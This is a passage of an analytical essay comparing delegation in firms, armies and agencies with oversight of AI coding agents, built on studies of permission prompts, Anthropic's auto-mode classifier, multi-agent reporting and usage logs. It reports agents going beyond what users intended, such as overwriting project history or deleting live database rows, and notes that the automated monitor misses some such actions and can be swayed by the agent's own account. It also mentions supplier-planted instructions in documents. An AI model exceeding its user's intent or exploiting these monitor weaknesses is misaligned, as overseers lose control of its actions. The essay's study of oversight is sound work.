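That pattern makes the experiment weaker evidence for local knowledge than it first appears. Anyone can read an invoice for printer paper in a minute, so the monitors were not slow because the information was hard to absorb. They had other reasons for delay, or no reason to hurry. The officers gained mainly because they no longer had to go through bad monitors. An organisation with quick and honest monitors might have gained little from the change.

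The experiment is still relevant to permission prompts, which are also approvals given in advance. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, which summarizes the work, concludes that checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and suggests greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. Auditors can choose which purchases to examine, and nobody has to wait for them. This works for toner because an overpriced box costs the government only a little money, and it can buy the next one from another seller. Auditing afterwards would also work for the coding agent's file copies, but not for deleting the old database.

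### Generals with radios and cameras

Armies had more reason than firms or public agencies to delegate when communication was poor, so they are a clear test of what happens when it improves. In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld wrote that American commanders in Vietnam had radios at every level and could fly over the fighting in helicopters. A company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling above him, the brigade commander higher up, and the division commander above that. Each wanted him to tune to a different frequency and explain the situation.

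The senior officers' new view of the battle left out much of what the man on the ground knew, so they had to ask him, which took up his attention when he had least to spare. In the earlier models, the effort of absorbing information falls on the principal, but in Vietnam the agent also had to put effort into explaining.

Short command tours contributed, along with technology. Many officers held a command for only about six months, which left juniors inexperienced and gave seniors a career reason to be seen directing a fight. An army with longer tours might have used the same radios differently.

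Van Creveld argued that an organisation with less information than its task requires can either process more information or rearrange itself to need less. He thought that armies since antiquity had usually done better when they rearranged themselves. But he also admired what he called the directed telescope, a trusted officer or other means by which a commander could look closely at any part of the army without relying on its reports. An engineer does something similar by opening ten of the coding agent's 400 files without telling the agent which ten.

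Drone video gave commanders the view they had once had from helicopters, at much less risk. P. W. Singer, who writes on military technology, opened his article *Tactical Generals* (2009) with a four-star general who had spent two hours watching live footage of a compound. After seeing two insurgent leaders go in and armed men come and go, the general decided that the compound was a legitimate target, ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb.

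Much of what the general did is defensible. Whether to risk killing civilians is partly a question about ends, he is accountable for the decision, and he made a serious attempt to learn the facts by watching for two hours. But the size of the bomb is a question of means, and officers far below him knew more about it. Singer worried that generals who can do a captain's job will neglect their own, and that captains will not learn to make decisions.

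Spending two hours on each decision also limits how many a general can make. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the American special operations task force in Iraq, wrote in *Team of Teams* (2015) that it carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300, about ten a night, in August 2006. At two hours each, a general would have needed about twenty hours a day to decide on them all.

McChrystal had the video feeds and could have directed the raids. Subordinates had been waking him to approve strikes, but he came to think he added little, because he usually had to rely on the judgement of the people who had studied the target. So he let them decide while he kept watching, an approach he called "eyes on, hands off". He had expected faster but somewhat worse decisions, and reported that they became both faster and better.

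Before he delegated, McChrystal put a lot of effort into making sure people knew what was going on elsewhere. The task force held a daily video briefing that about 7,000 people eventually attended. Even if each person attended for only an hour, that took 7,000 hours of attention a day. McChrystal had to use meetings to spread the kind of information that prices carry in Hayek's account.

His account is a commander's description of his own success. The task force also gained drones, analysts and experience over the same two years, there was no second task force under the old rules for comparison, and the number of raids does not measure how many hit the right house. The account is good evidence that a commander with excellent communications can find it unworkable to have every decision referred to him, but much weaker evidence that delegation caused the results.

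### From human agents to AI agents

Some of the gains from delegation in these cases came from its effects on people, which are unlikely to carry over to an AI agent. In Punjab, officers with more authority spent more time on purchasing. Singer's captains need practice at deciding because some of them will become generals. Other things being equal, the company can therefore expect to benefit less from giving an AI agent discretion than a study of human managers would suggest.

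A coding agent is harder to follow than a plant, because an executive reads about as fast as a plant manager and can keep up by spending enough time, while an engineer can't keep up with the agent. Explaining is easier for the agent, though. A company commander under fire had to choose between fighting and talking, whereas an agent can usually pause and answer at length, with some delay. Vietnam's lesson about demands on attention therefore applies more to the engineer than to the agent.

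An AI agent can't be bribed with cash, so it doesn't face the temptation the auditors did. The people it deals with can still mislead it, for instance if a supplier plants instructions in a document that the agent will read. The remedies from Gujarat therefore still look useful. The company can choose the checker itself, make sure the checker doesn't depend on the party under inspection, and repeat some of the measurements.

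Aghion and colleagues found that decentralized firms made more varied decisions about jobs and products across their plants, as one would expect if managers were responding to different conditions. Plant managers also make different mistakes, which headquarters can compare. Copies of one AI model will respond to the different files they are given, but if the model tends to treat odd records as errors, every copy will do so, and comparing the copies would not reveal it.

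Firms also change slowly. In the surveys that Aghion and colleagues used, how much a firm delegated in one year strongly predicted how much it delegated in the next, and the centralized firms suffered in 2008 partly because they could not reorganise in time. A company can change an AI agent's permissions in a minute, so it could widen the agent's discretion when events move quickly and narrow it before a step like deleting the old database. Somebody still has to notice that conditions have changed, which headquarters found hard in 2008.

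The human agents in these studies had usually been in their jobs for a long time. A plant manager knows which customer always complains and which machine fails in wet weather. But Gujarat's regulator had dealt with the state's factories for years and still had poor information about them. A coding agent that started this morning may have read more of the company's files than any employee, but it has never spoken to the finance department.

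## Experiments with human reviewers and with agents that must share information

Punjab's monitors had to approve every purchase before payment, and the officers did better once they needed less of that approval. Someone using a coding agent can be in the monitor's position many times an hour, because the agent may show a permission prompt before each command it runs. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code, tested how well people do this job and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

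### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment used only for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

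Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, a feature in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also counted how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
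|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer after the automated check would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. A company can shorten a queue by adding reviewers, but it would take about fifteen people, each with a 13.6% catch rate, to match the automated check, even if they made their mistakes independently.

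Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the gap, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and testers who approve everything without reading may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

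The trial has other weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product and announced the results together with its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose, and a developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that most empirical work on oversight uses controlled and largely artificial checking tasks, as this trial did. Still, even a good deal of bias would not account for all of a 75 percentage point gap. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the developer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Willison prefers to run agents without access to anything they could badly damage.

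The trial's most important limit for the question of local knowledge is that the danger was visible in the command. Testers could read the command in seconds and needed no knowledge of the project to see the danger. The trial therefore measured attention, and it shows that full referral can fail even when each item is easy to understand. The engineer with the customer database has a harder job, because a command that merges duplicate records looks routine, and only somebody who knows about the billing script or the promise to the auditors would have a reason to stop it.

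Automated checks also do worse when the answer depends on what the principal wants. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go further than its user intended. Auto mode let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with auto mode.

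The check normally sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When the same engineers also gave it the agent's own messages and the contents of what the agent had read, it did worse on the 52 cases. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the verdict with its own account of events. If so, something like the anchoring that affects people can also affect an AI reviewer.

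### Whether the prompts are to blame

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, would blame much of the testers' failure on design. A person using an agent has to pursue a goal of their own while also judging the safety of each step, and the interface gives them little help. They argue that overseeing an agent for long periods also wears down the skills that oversight needs, so people are least ready to step in when it matters most. Their proposed remedies include:

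- showing the reviewer a finished unit of work instead of each action
- making the reviewer record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation
- enforcing breaks and rotating reviewers between tasks
- planting known errors to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention, much as the trial did

The trial can't test this objection because every tester had the same kind of prompt. Some evidence supports it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission prompts. This suggests that people engage more with plans, although plans also contain more to disagree with.

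The drop from 17% to 5% gives a rough idea of how much breaks and rotation could achieve. Even if they kept every reviewer as alert as the testers were early on, reviewers would still miss about five dangerous commands in six. Most of the improvement would have to come from changing what people review and what they have to do when prompted. That may be possible, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi report no experiment, and they acknowledge that users may dislike interfaces that stop them relying too much on the AI.

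Their remedies also overlap with Anthropic's. They recommend that machines check whatever needs no judgement and that people keep their attention for the rest, which would mean fewer prompts. Unlike Anthropic, they want people to keep reviewing the work in batches. But batch review brings back the effort of reading, and it happens after the agent has acted, too late to prevent a deletion. For such steps they recommend that the agent stop for explicit verification, perhaps with several options to choose from.

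So the objection weakens the conclusion that people can't review agents, but it doesn't justify requiring approval for every action. A company that wants a human decision about the duplicates should ask for it separately, at the start of a session, rather than after fifty other prompts.

### What a lead agent never hears

The testers could see the crucial fact, but in practice the decision-maker may never receive it because somebody left it out of a report. Researchers have studied this problem with AI agents on both sides, which removes human fatigue and most conflicts of aims from the comparison.

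Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, gave agents 11 tasks that involve reading a company's documents and reporting warning signs to a prospective buyer. They planted 73 conflicts by changing numbers, such as a year's revenue, so that documents contradicted one another. They compared three arrangements at the same cost: one agent working alone, a lead agent that could choose to hand reading to worker agents, and a lead agent that had to leave all the reading to workers and saw only their reports. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

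| Arrangement | Agents read both conflicting numbers | The lead had both numbers | The final report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Lead may use workers | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Lead must use workers | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Compulsory workers read more and found both numbers more often than a single agent did, yet the lead ended up with both only about half as often. The effect on the final report was small, about 58 flagged conflicts against 71 out of 438.

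The team flagged more of the conflicts than a single agent did when one worker had read both numbers (34.2% against 22.5% on the same cases), but fewer when different workers had read them (10.0% against 18.9%). A worker who has seen only one revenue figure has no reason to think it notable, and engineers who divided up the 400 files would have the same problem.

The single agent also often failed to flag conflicts between numbers it had read. It had read both numbers in half the cases and flagged the conflict in only about a third of those. The best arrangement let the lead read originals as well as reports, which resembles van Creveld's directed telescope. Most of that advantage came from Claude Haiku 5.5, which used workers in every run and flagged 30.1% of conflicts, compared with 15.8% when it worked alone. The other two models used workers in fewer than half their runs, and the lead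 did most of the reading itself.

### Facts that nobody thinks to mention

Psychologists have long studied groups whose members each hold a different piece of the answer. They call this kind of problem a hidden profile. The facts that everybody knows point to the wrong choice, and the group can identify the right one only by combining facts that single members hold. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a way to control how agents communicate, summarizes the human research. Groups spend much more time on what everybody already knows than on what only one member knows, and they find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

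Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such problems for AI agents. In one, four agents must choose a place of safety. All four know that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that West City lies across a bridge. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, reached by its driveway.

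Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was correct 80.7% of the time. On the three problems that people also tried, the accuracy of human groups rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact. Larger groups of agents did worse, and discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points for groups of three but by less than one point for groups of seven.

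The agents could use the facts once somebody stated them. On 18 of the problems, Li and colleagues made each agent start by disclosing everything it knew, and accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding an agent that summarized the discussion raised accuracy only to 24.1% and 71.3% respectively, since a summary can't include facts that no agent has stated.

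Complete disclosure is a form of full referral, and it was easy here because each agent had only a few facts. A coding agent with 400 files can't disclose everything to a human. But a much lighter rule worked nearly as well: each agent had to state one or two facts relevant to the decision and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Accuracy rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The company could require the same of its coding agent, which would then have to find a reason against merging the duplicates before recommending it.

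The researchers generated most of the problems automatically and kept only those that agents usually failed with partial facts but solved with all of them, so the results are weak evidence of how often everyday work has this structure. The models also date from 2025 or before, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss with newer models in realistic documents.

### Handing over what the agent has not worked out

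Sometimes an agent leaves a fact out because it doesn't yet know that the fact matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small computer games whose rules the player has to discover. In one, a player must set two dials to match what some lamps indicate, then press two buttons in the right order within a few moves. An agent that doesn't know the rules fails, but one that has read a statement of them in 300 characters or fewer almost always succeeds.

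One agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. For comparison, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, most chains had reached the level that a single agent reached after about four. The chain lost from 19% (GPT-6 Astra) to 48% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of what the single agent had learned.

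Liu then looked for the cause of the loss. A new agent given the complete record of earlier rounds did as well as the agent that had played them, so changing agents was not the cause. Shortening the record to 300 characters caused some loss. For the two strongest models, the biggest loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could consult the whole record, notes of the same length recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, on the games where they had lost most. Telling the writer to record evidence or keep a running list of open questions helped little.

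The loss nearly vanished in games that a model could work out within two rounds. Once an agent understands a rule, it can state it in a sentence. Before that, it has only scattered observations, and it leaves out the ones that don't yet mean anything to it.

That helps to separate decisions that an agent can refer with little loss of information from those it can't. If the coding agent has worked out why the billing script creates second records, it can tell the engineer in one line. If it has only noticed that some duplicates look odd, a short report will probably leave out the clues that would have explained them. Another AI agent could take over without loss by reading the full log, but a human who can't read the log has to rely on the report. Games with tidy rules are very different from company software, and Liu does not claim that losses of the same size would occur there.

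### A judgement is a poor substitute for the facts

Agents often report a verdict to the agent above them, such as being 95% sure that a record is an accidental duplicate. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show that even an honest verdict may contain very little information. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. Combining their estimates doesn't reveal whether the connectors match, but exchanging the connector names does.

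In a test with 60 orders and products, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer 44 times, while passing on the specifications gave it 60 times. The delegation models avoid this problem by assuming that the agent knows the right action by itself, so a truthful report of one number is enough. When each side has only half of the information needed, reporting a number truthfully isn't enough, and handing the decision to either side fails too. This is true of the engineer and the coding agent, since one knows about the promise to the auditors and the other knows about the duplicates.

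Chu and Shen also compared asking for information with sending it without knowing what the recipient needs. One agent held a table of repair decisions and another knew which error code had come up. With a tight limit on message length, the agents answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent stated its code first, but only 74 when the first agent had to send as much of the table as would fit. A more compact format removed this difference for small tables. With 1,024 entries, the whole table fit in the compact format, but the receiving agent answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until the researchers let it reason for longer.

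The models were small ones from the Qwen family, and the tasks were artificial. A still smaller model from another family gained nothing from asking, because it usually left out the code. Other experiments support the same conclusion about what a report should contain. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) had subagents send their lead a summary of progress, a request and the supporting evidence. Removing any of the three reduced success, and removing the evidence reduced it most.

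### What the lead leaves out

Information can also be lost when an agent delegates work. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI can build working AI agents, a lead agent delegated the programming to a coding subagent that saw only what the lead wrote to it. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead had a detail that the subagent needed but did not pass it on. Most of these builds were systems for reviewing compliance with rules. Among these systems, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Builds that lose details may be harder in other ways too, so the lost details probably don't account for the whole gap.

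*AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways of briefing subagents on 50 general research tasks. Subagents that received only an instruction lacked important clues from earlier steps, while those that received everything the lead agent had seen got a lot of irrelevant material. Subagents did best with a selection of what the lead had seen, which requires a lead that can tell what will matter.

### Where central coordination won

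The clearest results in favour of central control come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. In the centralized teams, a lead agent divided the task among subagents and combined their findings.

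| Task | Success of one agent | Success of a team under a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing real software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Work at a command line | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in a building game | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis suits a team with a lead agent because its parts are nearly independent. One subagent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings, and their findings are easy to combine. In the building game, each step depends on the one before, so agents that divided the work had to send messages about things a single agent could see directly. Teams without a lead, whose members talked directly to one another, also beat the single agent at finance, with 60.9%, and did better than centralized teams at web research and office tasks.

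A lead also caught mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose agents never communicated and 4.4 times in teams with a lead. Those figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, so the error figures overstate the practical difference.

Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could do about 45% of the tasks alone, and newer models will pass that mark more often. This suggests that one agent should usually handle a tangled problem like the customer database alone. We can't infer from this whether a human should approve the result, because every lead in the experiment was an AI that could read as fast as its subagents.

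### Letting the agent ask

A company could also leave the work with the agent and let it ask for the information it lacks. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much that helps. They took 500 real software bug reports detailed enough for a programmer to fix the problem, and had an AI model write shorter versions that left out much of the detail. Coding agents then worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

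Asking questions raised success by up to 74% compared with working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 used the answers best, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with full information. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of theirs, and Llama 3.1 only 54%.

The researchers had to require questions to get these results, because the agents almost never asked otherwise. In a separate test where asking was optional, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports. With strong encouragement it failed on 18%, and it rarely asked needless questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. An agent that is free to choose whether to ask may therefore decide too much alone because it hasn't noticed that anything is missing.

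Good questions were few and specific. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the software should behave. This matches the division of labour that Garicano's model implies, where an agent looks up what it can and refers the rest. When the researchers made Qwen 3 Coder ask questions, it asked roughly six and often requested facts it could have found in the files. *Asking What Matters* (2026) has since measured which kinds of missing information most harm coding agents, and used the results to train models to ask better questions.

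Answering four questions at a minute each takes the user far less time than reading what the agent has read. But the simulated user replied at once, always cooperated and had the complete report. A real user may be in a meeting, or may never have decided what the software should do. The shortened reports were also vaguer than most incomplete reports that people write, which probably makes asking look more valuable than it usually is.

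The experiment does fit the promise to the auditors well. If the agent had asked whether it was allowed to change customer records, the engineer would have had a reason to mention the promise and could have answered without opening any files.

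## Usage records from deployed agents

The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* answered every question at once. Real users take longer, and Anthropic, which has built much of its work around its own agents, has measured how long its employees keep those agents waiting. For *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) drew on usage logs, calendars, staff surveys and 17 interviews. They call human attention the bottleneck for what the agents produce. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", which became the headline of Fortune's report on the study (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

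### Agent hours and waiting time

By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An interactive session is one that an employee starts and steers, so the figure excludes agents that run unattended. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the method. Agent hours are the total time in these sessions, including every subagent's time but excluding any wait of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are the headcount multiplied by 40 hours a week.

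The ratio measures how much work agents do, which can be far more than a person has to follow. If an engineer starts one agent and it runs five subagents for an hour, the count rises by six hours, though the engineer may get only one report. The ratio also depends on the assumed working week, and would fall from 6 to 4.8 if employees worked 50 hours. Even then, no employee could have watched all this work as it happened.

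The logs also show that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. This isn't necessarily waste, because it includes the time between an agent finishing one request and the user typing the next. If an agent works for one minute and the engineer then spends four minutes reading the result and deciding what to ask for, the agent has been idle 80% of the time even though nothing has gone wrong. An idle session uses almost no computing power, so a company can afford many of them. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

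The figure is more useful for showing what would speed up these sessions. Doubling the agents' speed would shorten them by only 10%, while halving the waits would shorten them by 40%. Delegating more would remove only the waits in which the agent had a question it could have settled alone. The 80% figure combines these with waits in which the agent needed a new task.

Waiting does harm when the work has a deadline or somebody else depends on it, and agents seem to be bad at telling people when that is so. One engineer in the study, whom Hochstein quotes, compared them to children who sound as worried about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. Simon's advice to handle urgent decisions separately is hard to follow if an engineer has to read every request to find the urgent ones.

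### Reading everything the agents write

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read all the output of their interactive sessions. They counted the tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce, and converted them at 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute. Non-technical employees would need about half their working week. Hochstein gives the figures by department, from which the number of words follows:

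| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6,360,000 |

The engineers could not read all their agents' output even if they read for all 168 hours of the week. Much of it probably isn't worth reading, because agents write drafts that they later replace, and engineers can test code without reading every line. On the other hand, few people can review code at 250 words a minute.

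The estimate also covers only what the agents wrote, not what they read. The coding agent with the customer database reads 400 files and may write two sentences, which would add about ten seconds to the engineer's reading time. The knowledge that might justify giving the agent discretion is in the 400 files. So full referral would take longer than estimated, and even the estimated time is more than engineers have.

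The researchers compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same directory. The two kinds were equally likely to be removed within 90 days or to need reverting. This is fairly good evidence that agents' code need not be worse even if engineers can't read most of it, but engineers may have given agents the easier jobs. These measures also don't capture faults that nobody noticed. A merge that wrongly combined two contracts could easily survive for 90 days.

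Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents. In a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries classified by an AI model, this "meta-work" made up 22% of sessions, up from 10%. It includes writing standing instructions, building dashboards and having one agent review another. One employee built an agent that sorts requests from other agents. Some of the attention that delegation saves therefore goes into supervising the agents as a group.

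The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which people have to discuss. McChrystal's daily briefing had a similar purpose.

All these figures come from a company that sells the agents and has not published the raw data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic's staff are also unusual because they are under pressure to use Claude for everything. Their reading load better reflects what heavy users of agents will face than what most companies face now.

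### Approving commands and rejecting plans

On its own, the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who looked only for danger would approve 99.9% of them. Stronger evidence comes from the trial in which testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands, and from what users do to avoid the prompts.

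Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts.

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts. This might mean that they judge purposes and approaches better than particulars, or only that a plan has many steps they could object to. If users objected to each step 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps. So they may be no more attentive to each step of a plan than to each prompt. Reviewing plans would still be a better use of their time if reading one plan takes less effort than answering 13 prompts, which on average produce as many rejections.

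Other records fit the idea that people concentrate on purposes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and sort them into planning and execution. Planning decisions included what to do and what counts as done, while execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

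This resembles the division between ends and means in the Army's 1905 regulation, and people seem to have arrived at it without any doctrine. But the classification depends on recognising which decisions concern ends. Merging two records would probably look like execution, because the agent does it by writing a line of code, but it also determines who counts as one customer. Users also left nearly a third of the planning to the agent. And the records don't show whether the plans that users rejected were worse than the ones they accepted, so they are better evidence of what people pay attention to than of how well they judge it.

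### What each side has to tell the other

The coding agent knows about the billing script and the engineer might know about the promise to the auditors. Usage records show how often each side is missing something that the other has. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, an AI model read 500,000 cases in which users interrupted Claude Code and 500,000 in which it stopped by itself. It then grouped the reasons:

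| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
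| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Almost half of the agent's stops were to find out what the user wanted, either by offering a choice of approaches or by clarifying a vague request. Another third were to get things the agent couldn't get for itself, such as a password or the result of a test on the user's machine. In these cases the user had the local knowledge. Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval, the kind of referral that permission prompts provide.

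The interruptions show that agents often lack local knowledge too. An agent may have read hundreds of files and still not know that the team abandoned one of them last month. But users can supply only the context they notice is missing, and nobody would have interrupted the coding agent to mention the auditors. The 32% is therefore a poor measure of how often missing context led an agent to a bad decision.

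Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions also suggests that what the user knows affects the result. An AI model rated each user's expertise at the task in hand. One example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and who catches the month-end case the script gets wrong. Each prompt led to about 12 agent actions when the user was an expert and about five when the user was a novice. On similar tasks, novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or above did so in 28% to 33%. By contrast, people in software jobs did only slightly better than people in other jobs.

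Users who know more about the problem tend to leave more of the steps to the agent. Delegation models would predict the reverse, since principals in them keep the decisions they know most about. Experts probably delegate more because they can say what matters in a few words, so the agent needs to ask less. However, the same model judged success and inferred expertise from the transcript, and users may sound more expert when things are going well.

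### Experienced users and complex tasks

As people gain experience with agents, they let them run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt them more often. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. In a typical session of four turns, those rates would mean an interruption in about 19% of new users' sessions and 31% of experienced users' sessions.

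Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when it matters. That may well be true, but some of the rise could come from the change in settings. Users who have turned prompts off have to interrupt to stop a command that a new user could refuse when prompted. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The study did not establish how many problems they failed to notice.

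The pattern in other companies' agents is less reassuring. Anthropic examined about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The model also had no information about any later review.

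The number of steps probably explains much of the fall in human involvement on complex tasks, since a person can approve three steps but not 300. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, who approve less. Whatever the cause, people took part in a smaller share of the actions on the tasks where the agent had probably seen the most information that they hadn't. Claude Code partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic warns that it may not be asking at the right moments.

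In the study, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 100 actions an hour and referred only the irreversible ones would ask less than one question an hour on average. But these actions can be hard to recognise. For example, a merge of customer records can be undone only while the old database exists, and the merge command doesn't show whether the company has deleted it.

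### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in Claude Code sessions under manual approval and under auto mode. In May and June 2026 it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

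The comparison would be convincing if the safety systems flagged both kinds of session equally readily, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of each they flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The systems could also have flagged manual sessions more readily, in which case the real difference would be larger than the reported one.

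Users had also chosen their own mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, and developers who work on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. Even under manual approval, a person may not have seen the harmful command, because many users had written rules that let commands through. The comparison may therefore be partly between an automated check and no check. It gives some support to the tester trial, which had a cleaner design, but doesn't measure how much harm careful human review would prevent.

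### Records from outside Anthropic

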